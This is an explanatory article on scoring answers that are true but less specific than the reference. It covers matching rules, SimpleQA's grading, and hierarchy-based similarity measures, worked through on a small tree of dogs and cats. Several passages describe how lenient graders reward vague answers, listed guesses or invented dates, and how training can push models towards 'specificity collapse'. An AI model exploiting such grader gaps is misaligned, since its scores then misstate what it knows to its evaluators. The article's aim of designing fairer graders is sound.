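# Credit for correct but vague answers, and when it pays a model to be general

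## How one answer can be right at several levels of detail

Many questions have several correct answers that differ only in how specific they are. A photograph of a golden retriever is also a photograph of a retriever, a dog and an animal, so all four labels are correct. Dates and places work the same way. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), a paper on how to score factual answers, uses the example of when Barack Obama was born, which "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both answer correctly.

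In conversation this rarely causes trouble. It becomes a problem when someone has to score thousands of answers, either to test an image classifier or language model or to train one, since training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. The scorer has to decide whether "dog" counts as correct when the expected answer is "golden retriever", and if so, how much credit it gets. If "dog" gets full credit, the model has no reason to name the breed, but if it gets none, the model has no reason to stop at "dog" when it would only be guessing the breed.

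### Hierarchies, graders and two kinds of quality

A hierarchy is a set of labels ordered from general to specific. It is usually a tree in which each child is a kind of its parent, as a retriever is a kind of dog. The root is the single label at the top, a leaf is a label with no children, and a label's ancestors are all the labels on the path above it, including the root. Some large hierarchies already exist, such as the biological classification of species and WordNet, a Princeton database that orders tens of thousands of English noun concepts. Not every hierarchy is strictly a tree, since in WordNet, for example, nickel falls under both "metal" and "chemical element".

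The grader is the rule, program or language model that scores an answer by comparing it with the reference answer, which the grader treats as the truth. In most datasets of this kind, the reference answer is a leaf. A general answer is one that is true of the case but less specific than the reference answer.

In *Hedging Your Bets*, an early computer-vision paper on the subject, Deng, Krause and colleagues count a label as correct if it is the true leaf or any ancestor of that leaf. Correctness depends only on whether the label is true, while specificity is how far it narrows down the possibilities. Moving up the tree therefore never makes a correct answer wrong, and the root is correct for every picture. Deng and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels everything "entity" has perfect accuracy but is useless.

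A single score can't show both how correct an answer is and how specific it is. For a picture of a golden retriever, "beagle" is specific but wrong, while "animal" is correct but gives almost no information. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring correctness and specificity separately and giving partial credit to answers such as "conifer" for a Norway spruce.

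### A small tree of dogs and cats

Suppose a tree of labels divides animal into dog and cat, dog into retriever and beagle, retriever into golden retriever and Labrador, and cat into Persian and Siamese. For a photograph whose reference answer is "golden retriever", a model assigns these probabilities to the five leaves: golden retriever 0.38, Labrador 0.27, beagle 0.15, Persian 0.12, Siamese 0.08.

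These five numbers determine the probability of every other label. The node probability of a label is the probability that the true label is at or below it. To calculate it, we add the probabilities of all the leaves at or below that label. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) use this bottom-up sum in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, as Deng and colleagues did earlier. The sum for retriever is 0.38 + 0.27 = 0.65. Adding the beagle's 0.15 gives 0.80 for dog, and adding the two cats' probabilities gives 1.00 for animal.

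| Label | Leaves at or below it | Node probability | Information content (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| Retriever | 2 | 0.65 | 1.32 |
| Golden retriever | 1 | 0.38 | 2.32 |
| Labrador | 1 | 0.27 | 2.32 |
| Beagle | 1 | 0.15 | 2.32 |
| Persian | 1 | 0.12 | 2.32 |
| Siamese | 1 | 0.08 | 2.32 |

The sum is valid because the leaves don't overlap and together cover every case. A mongrel would break the second condition, since it is a dog but neither a retriever nor a beagle. Plaud and colleagues handle such cases by adding a child under the general label, in effect a leaf for "dog, and nothing more specific".

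The model's best guess at the breed is "golden retriever", but it assigns that answer less than a 50% chance of being right. It assigns "retriever" a chance of about two in three, and "dog" about four in five. Each more general answer is more likely to be right but less specific.

The last column of the table puts a number on the detail. Information content grows as a label covers fewer cases. Deng and colleagues calculate it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of all leaves minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of leaves under the label. With five leaves, "golden retriever" carries log₂ 5 − log₂ 1 = 2.32 bits, "dog" carries log₂ 5 − log₂ 3 = 0.74, and "animal" carries nothing, because it rules nothing out. (One bit is what an answer supplies when it cuts a set of equally likely possibilities in half.)

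The idea predates image classifiers of this kind. In 1995, Resnik's *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* proposed measuring the information in a concept as −log p, where p is the probability of encountering an instance of it. Resnik objected to the existing practice of counting steps in the tree because steps vary in size. In WordNet, a single link leads from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", and a single link also leads from "phytoplankton" to "living thing". In the dog-and-cat tree, "retriever" and "beagle" are each one step below "dog", but the step to "retriever" adds 0.58 bits and the step to "beagle" adds 1.58.

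Resnik's formula and the leaf count agree when all leaves are equally common. Otherwise, the formula's result depends on how common each label is. In a photo collection that is 90% dogs, the label "dog" carries only 0.15 bits, because someone guessing "dog" without looking would usually be right. The p in this formula is how common a label is before anyone sees the picture, whereas node probability is the probability the model assigns to the label after processing the picture.

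### Three reasons for saying "dog"

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's idea of a cooperative speaker, who says as much as the listener needs but only what the speaker has grounds for. A speaker who half-recognises the name Allan Peiper can answer "a cyclist" or "an Australian". Srinivas and colleagues call this a retreat, and the word is also useful outside Grice's framework for any case of giving a more general answer in place of a specific one. It implies no praise or blame, because the same retreat can have quite different causes.

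A model may give a general answer because it doesn't know anything more specific. Plaud and colleagues give the example of two cancers that look alike but need different treatments. A doctor who cannot tell them apart may do best to diagnose cancer and start a treatment that works against both. People naturally limit their answers to the detail they know. Yona and colleagues observe that a parent asked for a child's date of birth gives the full date, while someone asked for a celebrity's may offer only the year or the decade.

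If a grader gives full marks to any correct label, "animal" scores 1.00 on average in the example and "golden retriever" scores 0.38. Even a model that assigned "golden retriever" a probability of 0.95 would score better with "animal", so training on such a score would push it toward general answers without any plan or intention on its part.

The remaining cause is habit. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found in the 1970s that people name most things at a middle level of detail, called the basic level. They call a dog a "dog" rather than an "animal" or its breed, even when they know the breed. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) looked for the same preference in Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, two models that answer questions about pictures. They asked the models to describe the main subject of each picture in minimal words,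 using 50 pictures from each of 565 everyday categories. Llama used the basic-level word in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts on the picture's subject, the rates fell to 54% and 49%, which matches the way human experts shift towards more specific labels.

That result is only suggestive. Under the expert prompt, role-play used up part of the 30-token limit before the description began, which could lower the rate on its own. The pictures also had only everyday labels, so the experiment could not show whether the models could identify anything more specific.

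Better evidence for habit comes from *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Qwen2.5VL-7B, an open model for pictures and text, on photographs of cars and aircraft whose reference answers name the exact make or type. The model got 8% wrong, but almost 75% of its answers were generic, on a par with "dog" for a Samoyed, and about 4% matched the reference answer. When the researchers kept the best of 64 tries on each picture, generic answers fell to 25% and exact matches rose to 31%. They concluded that the model has much of the knowledge but fails to use it, perhaps because general words are much more common in its training text. Where even the best try was generic, they suspect the model lacks the knowledge.

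Scoring a model by the best of its 64 tries overstates what it knows, though, because the reference answer is used to choose the best try. If the model in the dog-and-cat example drew breeds at random according to its own probabilities, it would say "Siamese" at least once in 64 tries more than 99% of the time, even though it gives "Siamese" a probability of only 8%.

A simpler result in the same paper matters more. When the model had a single try per picture, adding "be specific" to the prompt cut generic answers from 74.5% to 45.6%, while wrong answers rose only from 8.1% to 11.0%. Correct, more detailed answers made up most of the difference. For this model on these pictures, much of the vagueness was a default that the prompt could change.

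The result does not carry over to every model. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) tried the same instruction on 13 somewhat older models, and it mainly produced more mistakes. Naming the subject did help. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object, and likewise for cars, pets and food, turned an average of 12.5% of generic answers into specific ones. The new wording probably helps by making clear that "flower" is too general an answer. It also gives the model a hint about the subject, but a model that can already see a flower gains little from that.

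A correct but vague answer doesn't show why the model gave it. Three models might all label the same photograph "dog" for different reasons. The first assigns equal probability to every breed. The second assigns 0.95 to golden retriever but was trained with a grader that gives both labels the same score. The third also assigns 0.95 to golden retriever, but uses "dog" because that is the usual word for the animal. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the model's probabilities, its answers when the prompt changes, or its behaviour before and after training on a particular score.

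Specificity collapse is a shift towards general answers that goes beyond what the model's uncertainty warrants. Suppose a model used to answer "golden retriever" with 0.95 confidence, and after further training it answers "dog" with 0.95 confidence. Its answers have collapsed if it is still as confident about the breed, but if that confidence has dropped to 0.38, the change may be sensible. How much doubt justifies a more general answer depends on how bad a mistake would be and how useful the detail is.

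Models can also be too specific. Srinivas and colleagues had Pythia, a family of research language models, complete sentences about real people and companies and about invented ones whose names hardly occur in the training text. The completions were overwhelmingly specific in both cases. No specific completion could be correct for the invented names, so only a more general one would have been honest.

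### Two ways for a grader to go wrong

If a picture shows a golden retriever, a grader that requires an exact match gives "dog" the same zero as "teapot". It therefore can't distinguish a model that has narrowed the picture down to three breeds from one that has recognized nothing. A grader that accepts any true answer has the opposite fault, because it gives "dog" the same full mark as "golden retriever".

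Adding more reference answers does not by itself solve this problem. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question asking where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. The listed answer is the Barbican Centre, which is in London. If "London" is not also listed, it scores zero despite being correct, but if it is listed, it scores as much as "the Barbican". Yona and colleagues cite earlier human evaluations in which such differences in detail accounted for roughly 10–15% of the disagreements between word matching and human graders.

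Both faults appeared when Conti and colleagues graded the same set of answers in two ways. One grader checked whether the exact words of the reference answer appeared in the model's answer. The other was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which judged whether the two answers agreed. On the car and aircraft pictures, a model called LLaVA-OV 7B scored 0.0 out of 100 on the word check, which tied it for last of the 13 models, and 76.7 with the judge, which ranked it first. InternVL2 8B ranked second on the word check and last with the judge. The judge's mistakes may explain some of this. But a third measure, which scores how close two answers are in meaning, put LLaVA-OV's answers further from the reference answers than any other model's, as one would expect if they were mostly true and mostly vague.

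## When a grader accepts a general answer as a match

Whether "dog" matches "golden retriever" depends on how the grader compares answers. Under the four basic rules, a grader accepts an answer if it has the same wording as the reference answer, has the same meaning, implies the reference answer, or is implied by it. Real graders often mix these rules. One statement implies another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so "it is a golden retriever" implies "it is a dog", but not the reverse.

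### Four matching rules

Requiring identical wording is the easiest rule to apply, but it rejects many good answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a paper on language models that predict events, gives the example of the reference answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model may well write as "FBI" or "F.B.I." Counting shared words also misjudges answers. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes a question about the weather in Southern California with the reference answer "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" scores 0.67 out of 1 on the usual measure of word overlap, although it leaves out the key word, "infrequent". In another example, "He never graduated from the university" scores 0 against the reference answer "no".

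Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. Yeh, Dong and colleagues use this rule in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) to group a model's repeated answers to one question. Graders usually apply it loosely. The instructions for grading science olympiad problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) allow a different name for the same compound, a change of units, and 6.69 in place of 6.7. Strictly, 6.69 and 6.7 don't have the same meaning, because 6.69 rounds to 6.7 but 6.7 doesn't imply 6.69, since 6.74 also rounds to 6.7.

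The other two rules each require implication in only one direction. Suppose the reference answer for a photograph is "retriever", which has labels both above and below it in the tree of dogs and cats.

| Answer | Same wording | Same meaning | Answer implies reference | Reference implies answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dog of a retriever breed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
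| Golden retriever | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dog | No | No | No | Yes |
| Something | No | No | No | Yes |
| Beagle | No | No | No | No |

If a grader accepts only answers that imply the reference answer, it rejects every answer more general than the reference, because a more general answer leaves open some possibility that the reference excludes. This rule can also accept a false answer. If the photograph shows a Labrador and the reference answer is "retriever", then "golden retriever" passes because it implies "retriever", even though it is wrong.

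If a grader accepts only answers that the reference answer implies, no false answer can pass as long as the reference answer is true. Deng and colleagues apply this rule when they count a label as correct if it is the true leaf or any of its ancestors. But the rule sets no limit on how vague an answer can be. If the reference answer is "retriever", it accepts "dog", "animal", "something" and even "a dog or a teapot", since all of them are true of any retriever.

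### How the question sets the level

None of these four rules depends on the question being asked. Quiz contest judges have long had to decide how specific an answer must be, and *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts the contests' rules for grading computer systems. If a question asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the reference answer is "France", "Europe" is wrong under these rules, but it would be accepted if the question's writer had wanted a continent. A shorter answer passes if it still contains what the question requires. When the question is who discovered penicillin, "Alexander Fleming" is enough to match "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming". "The Late Show" doesn't match "The Late Late Show with James Corden", because the missing words identify the programme.

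Bulian and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Given a question and the passage it asks about, one answer can replace another if it contains at least as much relevant information and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. The definition is deliberately asymmetric, so an answer that adds useful detail to the reference answer gets full credit, while one that drops relevant detail doesn't.

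Whether a general answer matches then depends on what is relevant to the question. In one example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question was which types of teachers were retiring. By the same reasoning, "dog" can replace "golden retriever" only if the question did not require the breed. People seem able to apply the definition consistently. Raters accepted 55% of the pairs whose wording differed, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. However, these questions were about a given passage, which usually makes clear what information is needed.

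"What is this?" gives much less guidance. In *How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (1958), the psychologist Roger Brown noted that the dog on the lawn is also a boxer, a quadruped and an animate being, and argued that people choose the name that is most useful for their usual purposes. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch and colleagues tested related ideas by asking people to list the attributes of things. People listed few for "furniture", many more for "chair", and hardly any extra for "kitchen chair". The basic-level name, in this case "chair", therefore supplies most of the information people associate with an object. By this standard "dog" is an ordinary and complete answer to "what is this?", and a grader that marks it down is adding a requirement that was not in the question.

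The basic level is not the same for everyone. Rosch and colleagues had expected it to be "maple" or "trout" for plants and animals, but their participants, who were not naturalists, treated "tree" and "fish" as basic. A forester would probably want a more specific answer than "tree".

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice expects a cooperative speaker to say enough (the maxim of quantity) and to say only what they have grounds for (the maxim of quality). Both maxims affect how much an answer should contain, and they can conflict. In Grice's example, someone planning a holiday in France wants to visit a friend and asks where he lives. The reply is "Somewhere in the South of France". This is too little information for a visit, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't make one up.

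A general answer can therefore be cooperative either because the listener needs nothing more or because the speaker has no evidence for anything more. The answer is complete only in the first case. The traveller in Grice's example got an honest reply but still cannot find the house, which is a reason to give such an answer less credit than a full match but more than a mistake.

### Grading instructions in use

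Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They tried to make the wording of each question determine how specific the answer should be. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would both be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

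A language model then grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it. An incorrect answer contradicts it. Any other answer counts as not attempted, so a true but general answer normally gets the same grade as "I don't know". For example, answering only that Obama has two children counts as not attempted when the question is what their names are.

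The grades for incomplete answers to that question are less obvious. Wei and colleagues list "Malia" alone as "incorrect", but they list a reply that names Malia and admits being unsure about the other child as "not attempted". Both replies name one of the two children. Grice's maxim of quantity explains the difference, because someone who asks for the children's names and hears only "Malia" will assume there is no other child.

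Wei and colleagues also tell the grader to give full marks to an answer that leaves out detail in the reference answer, if the question does not ask for that detail. "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city. "Michelle" is enough for the name of Obama's wife, since the surname is obvious.

The grader worked well on SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two grades. Much of this success probably comes from the controlled wording of SimpleQA's questions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used the same grading instructions on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, where the wording was not controlled in this way. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues,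 2023) had already studied 301 of those questions, some of which have correct answers at more than one level of detail. Both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" answer the question of when the 50th star joined the United States flag. SimpleQA's instructions do not specify how much detail a "when" question requires, so the grader has to guess.

Yeh and colleagues give their grader a looser instruction, which is to mark an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers the correct answer". They do not define "covers". If it means that the answer includes the reference answer among other statements, it adds little to "implies". But it could also mean that the answer is broad enough to include the reference answer, as "dog" covers golden retrievers. In that case every true general answer is correct, even "something", and nothing else in the instructions sets a minimum level of detail.

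The ambiguity matters because Yeh and colleagues study whether models express the right amount of confidence. On the broad reading, a model that confidently gives vague answers would look accurate and well calibrated. The effect should be smallest on multiple-choice questions, which make up one of the paper's three test sets.

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) labels each answer correct, partial, hedged or wrong. An answer is partial if it gives only part of the reference answer or is too broad or too narrow to identify it, such as a country when the question asks for a city. Only correct answers count towards the main score, but the separate label distinguishes partial answers from wrong ones. When Gan and colleagues reworded the grading instructions and graded 500 answers again, 97.4% received the same label.

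Giving partial answers no credit made little difference in their test, where only 2.2% of the model's answers were partial before training. It would have mattered far more on Angheben and colleagues' photographs of cars and aircraft, where most answers were generic.

### Places, dates, numbers and lists

Victoria is part of Australia, while a retriever is a kind of dog. For some questions the difference doesn't matter. Anyone born in Victoria was born in Australia, so "Australia" is a true general answer to "where was she born?" But if Victoria's government passed a law, it does not follow that Australia's government passed it, so "Australia" is a wrong answer to "which government passed the law?", even though it is directly above "Victoria" in a hierarchy of places.

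Kinds and dates can cause the same trouble. An airline that bans pit bulls does not necessarily ban dogs in general, and a shop that closes on 25 December does not necessarily close for the whole month. A grader can avoid these mistakes by comparing full sentences instead of looking up two labels in a tree.

A rounded number is a general answer, because it allows for a range of values. But a number on its own doesn't show whether the speaker has rounded it. If the true figure is 120,000, then "100,000" is false as an exact figure but true to the nearest hundred thousand. SimpleQA's grader treats "100k" as incorrect in this case, and "around 100k" or "more than 50k" as not attempted.

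SimpleQA originally required numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so the permitted error depended on how the reference happened to be written. With "120k" as the reference, 115k and 124k were both correct. But when the reference for a count of United Nations volunteers was 8,282, the grader rejected 8,333, which is only 0.6% higher.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, replaced this rule with a stated range for each number. The ranges allow no error for small counts up to 50, about 1% for most numbers up to 10,000, and about 5% for larger ones where estimates commonly vary. The new range for the volunteers is 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 is now graded correct. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 out of 100.

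A list of alternatives is also a general answer. In the tree of dogs and cats, "golden retriever or Labrador" covers exactly the same cases as "retriever". SimpleQA's original instructions nevertheless treated an uncommitted list of guesses as incorrect, even if one of them was right. Haas and colleagues changed the grade to "not attempted", unless the answer settles on one candidate, in which case the grader judges that candidate. They wanted a model to gain nothing by listing guesses.

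The newer rule is more consistent because a list and a general label give the listener the same information if they leave the same possibilities open. So a list should not get extra credit for containing the words of the reference answer, or lose credit for naming possibilities that a general label would leave unstated.

### References at the wrong level

Haas and colleagues found that some date questions in SimpleQA had reference answers that were more specific than the question asked for, while others had reference answers that were not specific enough. Too much detail in a reference answer does little harm if the grader requires only the detail the question asks for, as in the San Francisco example.

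Grading is harder when the reference answer is less detailed than the model's answer. Li and colleagues accept "August 3, 2009" when the reference answer is "2009", and Kamalloo and colleagues counted "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent. This is reasonable if the question asks only for the year or the century. But any other day in 2009 would also pass, so a model trained with such a grader would not be penalized for inventing the day. The grader can give credit for the year, but someone has to check the day against another source before it gets any credit.

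Another remedy is to supply accepted answers at several levels of detail, as Yona and colleagues do in their question set GRANOLA, but such lists are rarely complete. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) compares a language-model grader with a human annotator on 96 answers. The two agreed on 89.58% of them when the annotator used only a supplied hierarchy of accepted answers. Agreement rose to 92.71%, or three more answers, when the annotator also used outside sources. The paper suggests that the grader may have accepted true general answers that were missing from the hierarchies. Three answers are too few to show how common such gaps are.

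### A test for full, partial and no agreement

These rules and cases suggest a test that a person or a language model can apply in order:

1. Write the reference answer and the model's answer as full sentences that respond to the question. If they cannot both be true, there is no agreement.
2. Decide what level of detail the question calls for. If it asks for a breed, a city or a date, that is the level. If it doesn't specify, use the level at which people with the same purpose would normally answer.
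3. If the answer is true according to the reference answer and reaches that level, it agrees fully, even if the reference answer is more specific.
4. If it is true but stops short of that level, it agrees partially, provided it rules out something that the question left open. Otherwise it earns nothing.

The same answers about the photograph of a golden retriever can then get different verdicts, depending on the question.

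| Answer | "What is this?" | "What breed is this dog?" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | Full | Full |
| Retriever | Full | Partial |
| Dog | Full | None: the question already says so |
| Animal | Partial | None: the question already says so |
| Something | None: rules nothing out | None: rules nothing out |
| Beagle | None: false | None: false |

The last step sets a lower limit on how informative an answer must be, which implication alone does not. "Something" gets no credit for either question, and "dog" gets none when the question has already mentioned a dog. It is still worth recording these empty answers separately from false ones, as SimpleQA does, because they usually can't mislead anyone.

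The second step is the test's weak point, because people can disagree about how specific an answer should normally be. The test set's builders should therefore choose that level before seeing any model's answers. Under this test, "an aircraft" could be a full answer to "what is this?" even if the reference answer names the exact type. If the builders want the type, they should ask for it. Doing so can also make the model's answers more specific, as it did in Conti and colleagues' tests.

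## Measuring how far apart two labels are in a hierarchy

If "dog" earns partial credit when the reference answer is "golden retriever", the grader still needs to set the amount, which could be 0.9 or 0.1. Many graders calculate it from the positions of the two labels in the hierarchy. Most formulas use the lowest common ancestor, which is the most specific label that covers both. For "golden retriever" and "Labrador" it is "retriever", and for "golden retriever" and "beagle" it is "dog". If the answer is an ancestor of the reference answer, the answer is the lowest common ancestor.

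The formulas differ most in how they compare a true ancestor with a wrong sibling, which is a false label with the same parent as the reference answer. For a photograph of a golden retriever, this means comparing the true but vague label "dog" with "Labrador", which is close but false.

### Counting steps

The simplest measure is path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two labels. "Retriever" is one link from "golden retriever" and "dog" is two. "Labrador" is also two links away, because the route goes up to "retriever" and down again. A grader that uses path length therefore gives "dog" and "Labrador" the same score.

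Another measure is the height of the two labels' lowest common ancestor, where a label's height is the number of links down to its deepest leaf. "Retriever" has height 1, "dog" 2 and "animal" 3. Plaud and colleagues treat this as a measure for comparing one leaf with another, and it works badly for general answers. If the correct label is another breed of retriever, "retriever" and "Labrador" both score 1, so a model loses no more for naming the wrong breed than for leaving the breed out.

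Wu–Palmer similarity also accounts for how deep the labels are. In *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, Wu and Palmer (1994) were translating English verbs into Chinese and needed the nearest available concept when there was no exact equivalent. Their formula is 2 × N3 / (N1 + N2 + 2 × N3), where N3 is the number of labels from the lowest common ancestor up to the root, inclusive, and N1 and N2 are the numbers of steps from that ancestor down to each label.

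For "golden retriever" and "retriever", N3 is 3, N1 is 1 and N2 is 0, which gives 6/7, or 0.86. When the correct label is "golden retriever", the false answer "Labrador" scores 0.75, higher than the true answer "dog" at 0.67.

### Counting information

The other approach uses information content instead of counting steps. Resnik defines the similarity of two labels as the information content of their lowest common ancestor. If information content is calculated from leaf counts, "retriever" and "Labrador" both score 1.32 bits against "golden retriever", because anything below the common ancestor has no effect. Resnik's measure also has no fixed maximum, so a perfect answer scores more for a rare label than for a common one.

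Lin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity*, assumes that similarity rises with what two things share, falls with their differences, and equals 1 when they are identical. With some further assumptions, this leads to a formula that divides twice the information content of the lowest common ancestor by the sum of the two labels' information contents. "Retriever" scores 0.73, "Labrador" 0.57 and "dog" 0.48. Lin points out that Wu–Palmer is the special case in which every link in the tree carries the same information content.

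Jiang and Conrath (1997), in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, measure distance instead. In its simplest form, their formula adds the information contents of the two labels and subtracts twice that of the lowest common ancestor. The result has two parts:

- **Missing detail:** the reference answer's information content minus the common ancestor's.
- **Wrong detail:** the given answer's information content minus the common ancestor's.

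A general answer that is true contains no wrong detail, so its distance from the correct label consists entirely of missing detail. If the correct label is "golden retriever", the answer "dog" is 1.58 bits away. "Labrador" is 2.00 bits away, because it lacks one bit of correct detail and adds one bit of wrong detail.

The table gives all six measures with "golden retriever" as the reference answer. Lower is better for path length, height and Jiang–Conrath, and higher is better for the others.

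| Answer | Path length | Height of common ancestor | Wu–Palmer | Resnik (bits) | Lin | Jiang–Conrath (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retriever (true) | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Dog (true) | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1.58 |
| Animal (true) | 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.32 |
| Labrador (false) | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 2.00 |
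| Beagle (false) | 3 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 3.17 |
| Persian (false) | 5 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.64 |

Four of the six measures prefer "Labrador" to "dog". Path length gives a tie, and only Jiang–Conrath prefers "dog".

### Is a near miss better than a vague truth?

Formal requirements for a good measure do not settle this question. Plaud and colleagues call a measure "hierarchically reasonable" if it meets two conditions. A false answer must always score worse than its parent, so "retriever" must score better than "Labrador", and "cat" must score better than "Persian" even though "cat" is also false. A true answer must score better than its parent, so "retriever" must also score better than "dog".

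Resnik's measure and the height of the common ancestor both fail the condition on false answers, because each gives "Labrador" and "retriever" the same score. Lin's measure fails it too, because it gives both "cat" and "Persian" zero. The conditions only compare a label with its own parent, so whoever chooses the measure also decides whether a wrong but close answer like "Labrador" scores higher than a correct but vague one like "dog".

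Similarity measures tend to favour the near miss because their designers wanted to match people's judgements of similarity, and people consider a Labrador very similar to a golden retriever. The usual test used 30 pairs of nouns that 38 students had rated from 0 to 4. On the 28 pairs that WordNet then covered, Resnik's measure had a correlation of 0.79 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.66 for counting links. Ratings from a new group of people had a correlation of 0.90. Lin later reported 0.83 for his own measure on the same 28 pairs and 0.80 for Wu–Palmer.

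These differences are too small to show which measure is better. Jiang and Conrath's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.87 when they removed a single pair, "furnace" and "stove". People had rated the two as similar, but in WordNet they are in distant branches that meet only at "artifact". The students also rated only how similar the words were, not how much credit "dog" deserves when the right answer is "golden retriever".

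### Precision and recall along the path

Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili (2005), in *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, used precision and recall instead of a single distance. They were sorting scientific papers into a hierarchy of gene functions, and they replaced each label with the set of that label and its ancestors. Hierarchical precision is the number of labels shared by the answer's set and the reference answer's set, divided by the size of the answer's set. Hierarchical recall is the same number divided by the size of the reference answer's set. The hierarchical F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

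Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use the same measures but count the root as part of each set. The set for "golden retriever" then has four labels, which gives these scores:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retriever (true) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Dog (true) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Animal (true) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Labrador (false) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
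| Beagle (false) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Persian (false) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

In any hierarchy, an answer that is an ancestor of the reference answer has a precision of 1. All of the answer's own ancestors are also ancestors of the reference answer, so its whole set lies inside the reference answer's set. Precision is the number of shared labels divided by the size of the answer's set, and here the two are equal. A model that answers "animal" for every picture in this tree therefore has a precision of 1.00, and only its recall of 0.25 shows how vague its answers are.

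Kiritchenko and colleagues leave out the root, but this doesn't remove the problem. "Dog" still has perfect precision. They add up the labels over all cases before dividing, so "animal", which has no labels left to count, leaves the total precision unchanged. A model can still protect its precision by answering "animal" whenever it is unsure.

Recall alone has the opposite weakness, because it does not count wrong additions. "Labrador" and "retriever" both score 0.75. Moving from a label to one of its children can never lower recall, so a model graded on recall alone is not penalized for guessing a breed.

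The F-score column is identical to the Wu–Palmer column in the earlier table. For a single answer in a tree, the F-score is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total size of the two sets, which is Wu and Palmer's formula in other words. It therefore also puts "Labrador" above "dog". (The F-score for a whole test can differ, because Snæbjarnarson and colleagues average precision and recall over all pictures before combining them.)

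Unlike Wu–Palmer, the F-score has a setting, β, for the balance between the two kinds of error. The general formula is (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), and a β below 1 gives precision more weight. With β at 0.5, "dog" rises to 0.83 while "Labrador" stays at 0.75. The two tie when β is about 0.71, so a designer who wants a true "dog" to score higher than a false "Labrador" in this tree needs a smaller β.

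### Too general or too specific

All six measures in the first table are symmetric, so swapping the model's answer and the reference answer doesn't change the score. For example, Wu–Palmer gives 0.86 whether the model says "golden retriever" when the reference answer is "retriever", or "retriever" when the reference answer is "golden retriever". The score is the same even though the first answer adds a detail that the reference answer doesn't support and the second leaves one out.

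*Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) calls these errors over-specialization and under-specialization. Precision and recall distinguish them. The unsupported detail gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1.00, and the omission gives the reverse. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.86 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the errors. Keeping Jiang and Conrath's missing and wrong detail separate would also distinguish them, and graders of protein-function predictions do something similar.

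When every reference answer is a leaf, no answer can be more specific than the reference, but a symmetric score can still hide the direction of the error. A path length of 2 might mean that a model gave a correct but vague answer, such as "dog", or a specific but wrong one, such as "Labrador". An average path length therefore can't show whether a model is too cautious or too ready to guess.

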